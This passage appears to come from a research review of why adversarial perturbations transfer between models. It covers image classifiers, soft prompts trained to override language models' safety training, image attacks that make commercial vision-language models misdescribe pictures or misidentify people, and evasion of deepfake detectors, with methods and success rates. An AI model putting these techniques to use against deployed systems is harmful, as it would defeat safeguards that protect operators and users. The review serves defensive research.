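v = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖, then w ← w − α ∇L(w + v),

leaving out the usual penalty on large weights. The table gives average success rates in percent on ten target networks, with ResNet-50 as the source and a limit of 4/255 per pixel value.

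| Training of the source model | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, to completion | 17.8 | 56.1 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 20.0 | 70.2 |
| Weights averaged over late training | 20.8 | 60.3 |
| SAM with large ρ | 48.8 | 85.5 |

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) nearly tripled the transfer success rate on ImageNet, where early stopping hardly helped. Transfer was best at ρ = 0.3, six times the value used to improve accuracy in the original SAM paper.

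These results show that SAM produces better source models, but they are weaker evidence that flatness is the reason. Flatness is often credited with making networks more accurate on new data. Greater accuracy can't explain the transfer, though, because a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with the large ρ classified 67.9% of images correctly, compared with 69.8% after ordinary training. Gubri and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers dispute whether flatness explains accuracy.

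Weight averaging is another problem for the flatness account. It is known to reach flatter regions of the loss, but on CIFAR-10 it gave ten points less transfer than early stopping. Gubri and colleagues argue that averaging stays within the same basin of the loss, whereas SAM reaches a different one. If they are right, transfer depends on which basin the model reaches as well as how flat it is.

It is also unclear why flatness in the source's weights should matter to a target model. Two networks whose weights lie in the same flat region would behave alike, but most of the targets have a different architecture, so their weights don't lie near the source's. Flatness would have to work indirectly, perhaps by discouraging features that depend on finely tuned weights.

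Gubri and colleagues also tested LGV, an ensemble method that collects many versions of the source model during a few extra passes of training at a high learning rate. LGV raised success on ImageNet to 53.5% starting from an ordinary network and to 54.7% starting from a SAM network. The researchers regard LGV and SAM as complementary, but if they were, the gain from combining them should have been larger. The two techniques seem mostly to remove the same thing, possibly details that change from one version of the source model to the next.

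Flatness can also refer to the image instead of the weights. A perturbation lies at a flat maximum if the source's loss stays high when all the pixels change a little more. Several methods in the benchmark look for such maxima, and their mean success on the seven unseen networks varies widely:

| Method | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Gradient Norm Penalty | 42.7 |
| Reverse Adversarial Perturbation | 58.4 |
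| Penalising Gradient Norm | 75.7 |
| Maximin Expected Flatness | 86.7 |

All four beat plain momentum's 34.3%, so looking for flat maxima seems to help. But the wide range among them suggests that something else contributes, unless the methods differ greatly in how flat their maxima are. Measuring flatness at the finished perturbations would show whether they do. According to Yao and colleagues, a 2024 theory by Fan and colleagues also implies that flatness alone does not determine transfer.

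### A theory of ensembles

Yao and colleagues put the learning analogy into mathematical form. Let L_all(x) be the average loss on an image x over all the models that might be targets, and L_src(x) the average over the N source models. The ideal perturbed image x* maximises L_all within the permitted distance. The attacker can compute only L_src, and finds an image x̂ that maximises that. The *transferability error* is

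L_all(x*) − L_all(x̂).

In the invented example with one shared direction, the ideal perturbation raises the average loss of a large population of models by 1. A perturbation trained on one source model raises it by 0.45, an error of 0.55. Training on 16 source models reduces the error to 0.11.

The error is at most twice the largest gap between L_all and L_src on any image. This is because x̂ scores at least as high as x* on the source models, so x* can score higher on the whole population only if L_src is lower than L_all at x*, higher than L_all at x̂, or both.

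They then bound the gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, the transferability error is at most

4R_N + β √((18γ/N) ln(2^(2 + 1/γ) D/δ)),

where β is the largest possible loss, γ is a constant greater than 1, and D measures how strongly the source models depend on one another. If they are independent, D is 1.

R_N measures how much the source models' losses can be made to differ on the same input. To compute it, we give each model a random sign, +1 or −1, and find the input that makes the losses of the "plus" models high and those of the "minus" models low. R_N is the average of the best result over all choices of signs. It plays the same role here as a network's ability to fit random labels does in ordinary learning theory. Nakkiran's perturbations, which fooled one network and left ten others correct, are examples of such differences between models.

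For fully connected networks, R_N is at most a constant divided by √N, and the constant grows with the number of layers and the size of the weights. The theory therefore supports using more source models, making them less dependent on one another, and keeping them simple if they overfit.

The theorem gives a reason to expect improvement with more source models, but its bound is too loose to predict how much real ensembles will improve. The transferability error can never exceed β, so the bound is informative only when it is below β. If the source models are independent, R_N is zero and δ is 0.05, this requires at least 92 source models even with the most favourable γ. Yao and colleagues used at most 18.

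Its basic version also assumes that the source and target models come from the same distribution. In the invented example, suppose all the source models share a weakness that the targets lack, so that each source's loss rises by a + 2b, with the same b for all. The optimiser then raises the unseen models' loss by 0.45, however many source models it uses. An ensemble of convolutional networks could have this problem when the target is a transformer. Yao and colleagues discuss an extension to differing distributions, but adding source models from the wrong distribution can't remove a bias they all share.

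### What diversity means in the theory

Their second result splits the average loss into two parts. For a squared loss, with f(x) the prediction of a randomly chosen model,

L_all(x) = (mean of f(x) − y)² + variance of f(x).

Yao and colleagues call the first term vulnerability and the second diversity. A higher L_all means a lower transferability error, so they conclude that an attacker should choose strong and diverse source models.

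But the variance in this formula measures how much all possible models disagree about the finished image, not just how much the attacker's chosen models do. Choosing more varied source models changes this variance only by producing a different image, which might increase or reduce the disagreement. The term D in the bound is a better reason to choose dissimilar models.

A perturbation that makes models disagree more can even fool fewer of them. Suppose the correct label is +1 and a model errs if its prediction is negative. One perturbation makes half the models predict −1 and the other half +1. The mean prediction is 0 and the variance is 1, so L_all is 2. Another perturbation makes every model predict −0.41, which gives an L_all of about 2 with no variance. The second perturbation fools every model and the first only half, although their transferability errors are almost equal.

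In the experiments, the variance was about a tenth of the loss during the attack. When Yao and colleagues added source models on CIFAR-10, the variance was about a hundredth of the vulnerability term and sometimes fell, while attack success kept rising. More source models clearly helped, but these measurements give little evidence that variance was the reason.

The advice to keep source models simple has mixed support. Demontis and colleagues found that strongly regularised classifiers made better sources. For ResNet-50, however, Gubri and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on large weights reduced transfer, even though it should reduce the kind of complexity used in the bound. Yao and colleagues recommend simplicity only where the models overfit, but this advice is hard to test without an independent way to detect overfitting.

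### The families under one protocol

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares these remedies on the same 1,000 images with the same perturbation limit. The table gives the mean success rate, in percent, of the best untargeted method in each family. The source model is ResNet-50, except for the ensemble, which also uses the other three convolutional networks.

| Family | Best method | Three unseen convolutional networks | Four transformers |
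|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack, for comparison | | 49.6 | 22.8 |
| Gradient averaging and flat maxima | Maximin Expected Flatness | 93.6 | 81.6 |
| Changed inputs | Operator-Perturbation-based Stochastic optimisation | 98.7 | 94.8 |
| Feature objectives | Blackbox Feature-driven Attack | 90.4 | 73.5 |
| Changed source model | Distribution Relevant Attack | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Ensembles | More Bayesian Attack | all used as sources | 71.0 |

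A sixth family trains a separate network to generate the perturbations.

The best method overall applies random changes to both the picture and the operations on it. It fools ViT on 90.6% of images, compared with 7.5% for the plain ten-step attack from the same source. Convolutional networks and transformers therefore share far more weaknesses than ordinary attacks reveal. Transfer between them was low in many earlier experiments largely because the optimiser failed to find those weaknesses.

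A method's family is a weaker predictor of its success than these winners suggest. Among methods that change only how the attack uses gradients, mean success on the seven unseen networks ranges from about 25% to 87%. AI-FGTM, a later method, scores 31.5%, below the momentum method it was meant to improve on. Wang and colleagues found several methods that fail to beat older ones in the same family, and they attribute this to comparisons that left out strong competitors. Some methods that change the input had been compared only with gradient-based ones, although the two kinds can be combined.

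Less obvious choices can also distort a comparison. The newer published ResNet weights are more robust than the old ones, so results depend on which version a researcher downloads. Some studies test perturbed images at a higher numerical precision than an image file can store, so saving the images may remove part of the perturbation.

Methods also differ in computing time. The benchmark fixes untargeted attacks at ten steps, but a method that averages over 20 altered pictures computes 20 gradients at each step. Extra computation makes this averaging possible but doesn't guarantee transfer, as the comparison of one step with ten shows. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much computation they use.

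Their published averages need adjusting for two reasons. They include the source models, which favours ensembles because an ensemble's sources make up four of the 13 networks and defences. They also include an adversarially trained network that misclassifies about 40% of images under even the weakest attacks. It probably makes most of those errors on clean images too, and the success rate includes them because it counts every wrong label.

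Target networks stop being a fair test if researchers repeatedly choose methods by their scores on them, just as a test set does in machine learning. Many studies of transfer use the same few target networks. Gubri and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the stopping point and the size of ρ on different images and target networks from those used in the final test. Holding back a whole architecture family, such as all transformers, until a method was finished would show how much of the recent progress extends to models its designers had not already tried.

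## Must two models represent inputs alike for a perturbation to transfer?

The perturbations discussed so far change an image, and every network receives the same changed image. One can also perturb the vectors inside a network, such as the features at a middle layer. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that perturbations in data space, the space of inputs that all models share, can transfer, but that perturbations in representation space, the internal vectors particular to each model, transfer only if the models' representations are aligned.

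They proposed this to explain why some attacks transfer much better than others. Altered images transfer between image classifiers, and adversarial text transfers between language models. But in 2024, separate studies by Schaeffer and colleagues and by Rando and colleagues found that images designed to override one multimodal model's safety training had little or no effect on other multimodal models.

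### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta and colleagues start with a network that applies a readout w to H features:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

Given a network with features φ(x) and readout w, an invertible H-by-H matrix Q defines a second network with features Q⁻¹φ(x) and readout Qᵀw. The two changes cancel, since Qᵀw · Q⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x), so the networks give the same output for every input even though their features differ.

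Adding a perturbation d to the input therefore has exactly the same effect on both networks. Adding a vector δ to the features changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by

Qᵀw · δ = w · Qδ.

Suppose w = (3, 4). The most effective feature change of length 1 is δ = (0.6, 0.8), which raises the first network's output by 5. Its effect on the second network depends on Q:

| What Q does to a vector | Qδ | Rise in the second network's output |
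|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |
| Swaps the two entries | (0.8, 0.6) | 4.8 |
| Turns it by 90 degrees | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 |
| Turns it by 180 degrees | (−0.6, −0.8) | −5 |

An input perturbation avoids this problem because each network computes its own features from the changed input. The features change by φ(x + d) − φ(x) in the first network and by Q⁻¹ times that in the second, so each change is in the coordinates that network's readout uses.

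To estimate the typical loss, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation, possibly with a reflection. The fraction of the best attack's effect that transfers is then

R = w · Qw / ‖w‖²,

the cosine of the angle between w and a randomly rotated copy of it. This behaves like one entry of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the H entries add up to 1, so R has mean 0 and variance 1/H, and its average size for large H is about √(2/(πH)). For H = 4,096, the width of several common language models, that is 1.2%. Half the time, R is negative and the attack pushes the second network's output the wrong way.

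The paper says that the magnitude of harm falls exponentially with H, but its formula for the average shows a much slower decline, by half each time H quadruples. Only the probability of strong transfer falls exponentially:

P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2).

At H = 4,096, the chance that a tenth or more of the effect transfers is at most about 1 in 390 million.

The proof shows that two networks can share every weakness to changed inputs without having similar feature vectors, which agrees with the rotation result of Stevinson and colleagues for superposition. It is less informative about transfer in data space, where perfect transfer is guaranteed because the two networks compute the same function and so respond identically to any input. Real networks compute different functions, and image perturbations often fail to transfer between them.

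A random rotation is also a pessimistic assumption. In many layers, a network can reorder its units without changing its function, but it can't rotate its features freely. Suppose Q only shuffles the entries, and the readout weights have mean m and standard deviation s. The expected value of R is then m²/(m² + s²), because raising every unit by the same amount has the same effect in any order. If m is half of s, a fifth of the effect transfers on average, however large H is. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation, so the 1.2% is an illustration rather than a forecast.

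### Ten image classifiers

To test the hypothesis, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, varying only the random seed. In each run, they optimised a single perturbation to make one, three, five or seven source networks give 20 images of one class another chosen label. They added the perturbation to the images in some runs and to the output of layer 1, 5, 7 or 9 in others.

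Image perturbations worked about as well on the remaining networks as on the sources, or slightly less well. Perturbations of layer outputs also worked on the sources, but much less well on the remaining networks. Those made at layer 1 transferred best, possibly because the networks' features have diverged least there. Neither larger perturbations nor more source networks improved transfer. For internal perturbations, the hypothesis would predict this, because if each network has its own arbitrary coordinates, fitting a direction to seven of them doesn't show which direction would work on the eighth.

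The test conditions favoured image perturbations. All ten networks had the same architecture, there were only ten classes, and the smallest limit was 0.25 per value, which is about four times the common limit of 16/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The same limits may allow a relatively larger or smaller change at a hidden layer, where values have a different scale. But the internal perturbations were large enough to work on their source networks, so their size doesn't explain why they failed on other networks.

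### Measuring how alike two representations are

Gupta and colleagues measure the similarity of two models in two ways. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the vectors that the models compute for input i at some layer. The *average cosine similarity* over n inputs is

(1/n) Σᵢ cos(aᵢ, bᵢ).

The comparison matches the two vectors entry by entry, so both models need vectors of the same width.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) instead compares the relations among inputs. Put the vectors aᵢ in the rows of a matrix A and the vectors bᵢ in the rows of B, and subtract each column's mean. In its linear form,

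CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This equals the cosine between two tables, AAᵀ and BBᵀ, which list the dot products of all pairs of inputs in each model. The models may have different widths.

CKA and average cosine can give very different results. Suppose one model represents three inputs as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and another represents them as the same vectors rotated by 90 degrees, (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1). The dot products between inputs are the same in both models, so CKA is 1. Each vector is at a right angle to its counterpart, so the average cosine is 0.

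The two networks in the proof therefore have a CKA of 1 whenever Q is a rotation, even though feature perturbations hardly transfer between them. If the theory is right, a high average cosine, but not a high CKA, should predict transfer in representation space.

### Soft prompts on related and unrelated language models

A soft prompt is a set of learned vectors that a language model receives in place of word embeddings. Gupta and colleagues trained soft prompts of 80 vectors to override one language model's safety training, then gave them to other models of the same width. They used eight independently developed models in three groups, with widths of 2,048, 4,096 and 5,120. The prompts seldom overrode safety training in models other than the one they were trained on.

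They then fine-tuned Llama 3 3B on three data sets and saved each run at four points, which gave 13 closely related models including the original. The effect of the soft prompts transferred consistently between these models.

| Pairs of models | Average cosine | CKA | Did the effect carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned variants of one model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 | Consistently |
| Independently developed models | below 0.05 | about 0.4 to 0.99 | Seldom |

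Average cosine cleanly separates related pairs from unrelated ones, but some unrelated pairs have CKA scores as high as those of related pairs. We would expect this from the proof.

The high CKA scores may not indicate similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA is inflated when vectors are wide and inputs are few. For unrelated random vectors with H independent entries, CKA on n inputs is roughly H/(H + n). Gupta and colleagues used 100 inputs, so random vectors of width 4,096 would score about 0.98. Real features vary mostly along far fewer directions, which lowers this baseline, but the scores are hard to interpret without knowing its value. The average cosine doesn't have this problem, because the cosine of a single random pair at this width is typically only about 0.016.

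The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of coordinates, because fine-tuned variants also compute similar functions. One could separate the two effects by shuffling the entries of a language model's internal vectors and rearranging its weights to match. The shuffled model would respond to every text exactly as before, but the entries in each vector of a soft prompt made for the original would be in the wrong order. Shuffling those entries in the same way would restore the prompt's full effect. A soft prompt might therefore work on an unrelated model if someone could find a suitable way to translate its vectors.

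### Translating prompts that improve a task

The same pattern holds for soft prompts trained to help a model. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) moved such prompts between models with vectors of 768 entries. The prompts did extremely poorly on the new model, except when they moved between a model and a distilled copy, a smaller model trained to imitate it. The copies had probably started from the original's word embeddings, so the two would have had similar coordinates.

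Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, trained a translator, which they call a projector, from RoBERTa-large to the much larger T5-XXL. It is a small two-layer network that takes all the vectors of a source prompt, P, and computes

W₂ σ(W₁P + b₁) + b₂,

where σ is a non-linear function.

They trained the projector in two ways. One minimises the distance between the translated prompt and a prompt trained directly on T5-XXL for the same task. The other adjusts the projector until T5-XXL performs the task well with the translated prompt. They used one training task at a time, either judging the sentiment of laptop reviews or deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). The table shows T5-XXL's accuracy in percent on two sentiment tasks and two inference tasks, each with its own source prompt.

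| Prompt given to T5-XXL | Laptop (sentiment) | SST-2 (sentiment) | MNLI (inference) | SNLI (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on T5-XXL itself | 76.6 | 97.4 | 90.5 | 93.4 |
| Random | 19.8 | 49.0 | 31.8 | 31.9 |
| Translated: trained on laptop, by distance | 76.6 | 49.0 | 31.8 | 32.8 |
| Translated: trained on laptop, by performance | 80.3 | 89.3 | 32.4 | 33.6 |
| Translated: trained on MNLI, by distance | 19.8 | 50.1 | 90.5 | 32.9 |
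| Translated: trained on MNLI, by performance | 19.8 | 48.8 | 89.8 | 88.2 |

When trained by distance, the projector reproduced the one prompt it had learned and failed on everything else. It produced prompts that also worked on other tasks of the same type when it was trained by performance. Su and colleagues conclude that transfer between models is practical within a task type.

But the projector may not be translating much. Su and colleagues also found that, on a single model, a soft prompt for one sentiment task often works for another. A projector that turned every input into roughly the same good sentiment prompt would give similar results. If the projector translated between the two models' coordinates, the MNLI prompt should still have worked after passing through a projector trained on laptop reviews, but it scored 32.4%, about the same as a random prompt. A useful control would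 be to put random vectors through the trained projector and see whether the output still works.

Training by distance may fail because there is no single correct prompt to aim for. When Su and colleagues trained prompts for the same task on T5-XXL from different random starts, the average cosine between the prompt vectors was only 0.04. They therefore recorded which units in the model's top three layers were active for each prompt, and took the cosine between two such patterns. Between tasks on one model, this overlap correlated slightly better with transfer than the best measure based on the prompt vectors did, with rank correlations of 0.50 versus 0.45 for RoBERTa and 0.37 versus 0.34 for T5-XXL.

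*How Reliable Are AI-Generated-Text Detectors?* (2023) reused this kind of projector but continued training on the target model, so in that setup translation mainly saves training time.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) compared the two spaces more directly. It moved trained soft prompts to another version of a vision-language model, and also gave it a text description of each prompt, written by the original model. The raw vectors did better than the text on 18 of 20 object-detection data sets, by 2.3 points on average. This suggests that data space is not always better for transfer, but the description had lost much of the prompt's content, and versions of the same model may well have similar coordinates.

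### Is an image data or an internal representation?

Gupta and colleagues apply their hypothesis to multimodal models by treating an image as closer to an internal perturbation. The language model inside each multimodal model receives an image only as vectors from that model's own projector, whereas text reaches all the models in the same form.

Researchers first tested text on 16 open multimodal models. They optimised adversarial text on two models at a time and tried it on the other 14. The effect transferred completely to some models and not at all to others. It seemed to transfer better between models built on the same language model, while sharing a vision component made little difference.

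They then compared the features that the models compute for 100 CIFAR-10 images. No two models had similar features immediately after the projector, but models built on the same language model had highly similar features by the last layer. When the team skipped the encoder and projector and optimised perturbations on the vectors that enter the language model, the perturbations did transfer to other models. These results suggest that projectors make it harder for image perturbations to transfer.

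This doesn't show that image perturbations belong to representation space. Multimodal models receive pixels, as image classifiers do. If two of them computed the same function, a changed image would change both models' outputs identically, even if their projectors differed. Projectors can therefore prevent transfer only by making the models respond differently to the changed image, a case the proof doesn't address. The argument also risks circularity, because no result could refute the hypothesis if we assign image perturbations to data space when they transfer and to representation space when they don't.

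Whether image perturbations transfer between multimodal models therefore has to be tested, and the answer depends on the perturbation. Gupta and colleagues list studies in which perturbations did transfer. Those studies used visible, meaningful changes to the image, aimed for generally toxic output rather than control over the model's instructions, or fitted each perturbation to a particular case.

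### Misdescribed pictures on commercial models

Attacks that make a model describe the wrong picture have been much more successful. The attacker changes a photograph until public vision encoders give it features close to those of a second, target picture. If the perturbation transfers, a commercial model describes the target picture instead of the photograph.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, report results for commercial models current in September 2026. They used 100 pairs of pictures and a limit of 16/255 per pixel value. A language model judged whether each description matched the target picture. These are the success rates in percent:

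| Source models and method | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CLIP encoder, method from 2023 (three encoders tried) | 0–2 | 1–3 | 1–2 |
| Ensemble, M-Attack | 40 | 40 | 85 |
| Four CLIP encoders, M-Attack-V2 | 60 | 61 | 97 |
| The same four, plus InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 | 73 | 75 | 99 |

InternVL3-1B is a small multimodal model, and DINOv2 is an image encoder trained without text. M-Attack-V2 is the team's own method.

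The exact rates are uncertain. The complete method scored 68% on GPT-6 Astra in a separate test of its components, compared with 60% before, a difference that is unsurprising with 100 pairs. An attack can also succeed without making the model describe the target picture accurately. With the four CLIP encoders, descriptions contained all of the target picture's keywords in 20% of cases on GPT-6 Astra and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. At a limit of 4/255, every method tested was weak on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. None of this casts doubt on the main result, because the 2023 method almost never succeeded under the same judge.

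The improvement over M-Attack comes partly from averaging gradients. M-Attack matches a different random crop of the photograph to the target at each step. Zhao and colleagues found that gradients from consecutive steps were nearly perpendicular, even where the crops overlapped. Vision transformers cut an image into patches on a fixed grid, so moving the crop by a few pixels changes the content of every patch and the direction of the gradient. Averaging the gradients from ten crops per step keeps what the gradients have in common. Without averaging, success on GPT-6 Astra fell from 68% to 57%.

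In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) deliberately used a basic iterated attack, with an ensemble of public CLIP encoders and a perturbation limit of 8/255. In one experiment, they altered portraits of ten public figures so that each would resemble another of the ten, then asked four commercial models who was shown.

| Model | Did not name the right person (%) | Named the chosen person (%) |
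|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6 | 54.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6 | 35.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8 | 48.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4 | 22.2 |

The first column would include portraits that a model couldn't identify even without the perturbation. The second column is stronger evidence of transfer, because a model would rarely name one particular wrong person by chance. As with ImageNet classifiers, causing any error was easier than causing a specific one.

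*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) reports success rates of up to 93% on a group of models comprising GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The perturbations were made without querying those models, using source models that included CLIP, DINOv2 and several multimodal models. The paper also shows that ten vision encoders attend to noticeably different regions of the same picture, so encoders evidently don't have to process an image in the same way for a perturbation to transfer.

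### Shared encoders

The simplest explanation would be that commercial models contain public CLIP encoders or closely related ones. Their developers don't disclose which encoders they use, so the evidence comes mostly from open models.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tested an attack on four encoders. The attack succeeded in 82% of cases on a CLIP encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The paper calls these figures preliminary. They suggest that being closely related to CLIP can double the success rate, but that the attack still often works on other encoders.

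Zhao and colleagues' results support the second point. They tested InternVL3.5-8B on perturbations made with the four CLIP encoders. InternVL3, the previous generation, uses InternViT instead of CLIP, according to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026). With these perturbations, InternVL3.5-8B's descriptions contained more than a quarter of the target picture's keywords in 99% of cases, compared with 13% for the 2023 method.

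A source model without a CLIP encoder can work too. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) used ALBEF, an older vision-language model, to alter images and reports success rates of 67.7% on Claude 3.5 and 67.5% on GPT-4o. An attack counted as successful if the similarity between picture and caption, as measured by CLIP, fell below a reference value, which is a much weaker effect than making a model describe a chosen picture.

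The two models therefore don't need identical encoders, though similar training may help. CLIP, EVA-CLIP and SigLIP all learn by matching images with text, and Li and colleagues found that, in smaller networks, fragile features transfer better between models trained in similar ways.

### Converging representations

Encoders might also become alike without being derived from the same model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It reports that as vision models and language models grow, the two kinds represent the distances between items in increasingly similar ways.

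Gröger and colleagues tested how much of this agreement would arise by chance. They shuffled one model's vectors so that each picture was paired with the wrong text, recomputed the similarity many times, and found the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. They then rescaled the original score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to 0 if it was below τ. For example, a score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. Many studies report the best score over all pairs of layers, which favours deep models because more layers give more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues therefore calibrated that maximum as well.

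They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 pictures with matching texts. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. A second measure, the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, kept its correlation of about 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

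That conclusion is disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so convergence in overall structure remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ both in scale and in what they compare.

The outcome of this debate matters less for internal perturbations than it might seem. Rotating a model's vectors changes neither CKA nor the nearest neighbours, so two models could converge perfectly by both measures and still have unrelated coordinates. A soft prompt would not transfer between them without a translation. Convergence by these measures would therefore not be enough for the single representation-space attack that Gupta and colleagues suggest might eventually work on every model if representations converge.

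Convergence could matter more for images. If a perturbation moves a photograph close to pictures of boats in CLIP's feature space, another encoder in which images have the same neighbours might also place it near boats. However, the studies of convergence use natural pictures, and two encoders can represent all of those alike and still represent a perturbed one differently. Testing this idea would require finding the nearest neighbours of the perturbed photographs in encoders that were not used to make them.

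The attack of Zhao and colleagues succeeded on 98% of pictures with OpenAI's o3 (April 2025 version) but on only 60% with the newer GPT-6 Astra, whereas convergence would suggest better transfer to newer models. This is weak evidence against the convergence hypothesis, because OpenAI may have changed the encoder or made it more robust in the meantime.

### The effect the attacker wants

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues offer a third explanation. They say that a perturbation that makes one model misrecognise an image can do the same to others because it acts on low-level perceptual representations that different architectures share. They also say that images meant to change a model's behaviour transfer unreliably.

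To make a multimodal model misdescribe a picture, a perturbation only has to make the encoder's features resemble those of another picture. The projector and language model then work normally and produce a description that matches those features. To override the model's instructions, a perturbation must make the language model respond abnormally, which depends on the encoder, projector and language model together. Visual prompts are an intermediate case because they are meant to produce a correct answer, but training fits them to one complete multimodal model.

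The number of source models doesn't seem to explain the difference. According to Gupta and colleagues, override images transferred little or not at all even when trained on eight multimodal models, while perturbations trained on only four CLIP encoders made commercial models misdescribe pictures.

But the misdescription attacks and the override attempts differ in more than their aim. The misdescription attacks fitted a separate perturbation to each photograph to match the features of a real picture, whereas the override attempts used one image for many requests and optimised the probability of particular text. Gupta and colleagues say it is unclear which of these differences matters most. None of these studies varied only the aim while keeping the source models, the optimisation and the size limit the same.

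The effect an attack is designed to produce is still the best of the three explanations for why some image perturbations transfer between multimodal models and others don't. It is the only one that can explain why one perturbation transfers and another doesn't between the same two models, since their encoders and representations are the same in both cases. Similarity between encoders better explains why a misdescription attack succeeds more often on one model than on another. Convergence may contribute to that similarity, but nobody has yet shown that it makes perturbations transfer.

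## Which models are most exposed to each other's perturbations?

Perturbations transfer best between models that share a design, pretraining, training data or a type of defence. How much each matters depends on the attack and on the limit set on how much it can change the image. Differences in that limit also explain much of the apparent disagreement about adversarially trained models, which are trained on perturbed images to resist them.

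### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, made perturbations on small networks and tested them on larger ones. Their sources were three convolutional networks and one vision transformer, and their targets were seven convolutional networks and one transformer. They changed 2,000 ImageNet photographs by up to 16/255 per pixel value, using a momentum attack that averages gradients over darkened copies of the picture. These are the average losses of accuracy for ordinarily trained networks, in percentage points, recalculated from the full results:

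| Source | Convolutional targets | Transformer target |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 50 | 31 |
| Transformer | 36 | 50 |

Perturbations transferred better within each family than between families. But the transformer-to-transformer figure comes from a single pair, ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base, which are small and large versions of one design. Among the convolutional networks, perturbations also transferred better between close relatives. Those from DenseNet-121 reduced DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8%, while those from EfficientNet-B0 reduced it to 15%. EfficientNet-B7's accuracy fell to 26% with perturbations from DenseNet-121 and to 14% with those from EfficientNet-B0.

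In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, perturbations made on transformers seem to transfer to convolutional networks about as well as to other transformers. Adaptive Token Tuning, an attack designed for transformers and run on ViT, fooled four convolutional networks 70% of the time and three other transformers 75% of the time. For Token Gradient Regularization, a similar attack, both figures were 69%. In contrast, perturbations made on ResNet-50 with the momentum attack fooled other convolutional networks more than twice as often as they fooled transformers.

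Both patterns could arise if the convolutional targets are easier to fool. Suppose they are 15 points easier, and sharing a family adds another 15 points. A convolutional source would then do 30 points better on convolutional targets than on transformers, while a transformer source would do equally well on both. A test with sources from only one family can't separate the two effects.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

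Networks of the same design often share pretraining and training data too. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) separated these factors by training 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets. Three of the backbones, or underlying network designs, were convolutional and three were transformers. Four of the training sets each contained one kind of face (swapped, re-enacted, fully synthetic or edited), and the fifth contained all four kinds.

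The study perturbed 2,000 fakes by up to 8/255 so that each source detector would classify them as authentic, then tested them on the other 59 detectors, giving 3,540 ordered pairs for each attack. It counted only fakes that the target detector had caught before the perturbation. With only two labels, any error on a fake is the one the attacker wants, so a perturbation can't cause errors on these fakes without having its intended effect.

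One attack was AutoAttack, a standard combination of several methods. The other, CW-EOT, averages its gradient at each step over ten copies of the picture with slight rotations, shifts, rescaling and noise. It is also designed to push the source's score past the decision threshold by a fixed margin. Both attacks almost always fooled the source, but on other detectors AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time on average and CW-EOT 19.5%.

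Mamede and colleagues measured the effect of a shared backbone by comparing source-target pairs that had the same backbone with pairs that didn't, holding the pretraining and training data of both models fixed. They made similar comparisons for the other factors. The table gives the increase in success rate in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
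|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.3 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 (9.7 to 17.3) |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 (16.4 to 26.1) |
| Training data | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 (14.6 to 23.5) |
| Family, with different backbones | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.9) |

All eight effects remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Having exactly the same backbone matters much more than belonging to the same broad family.

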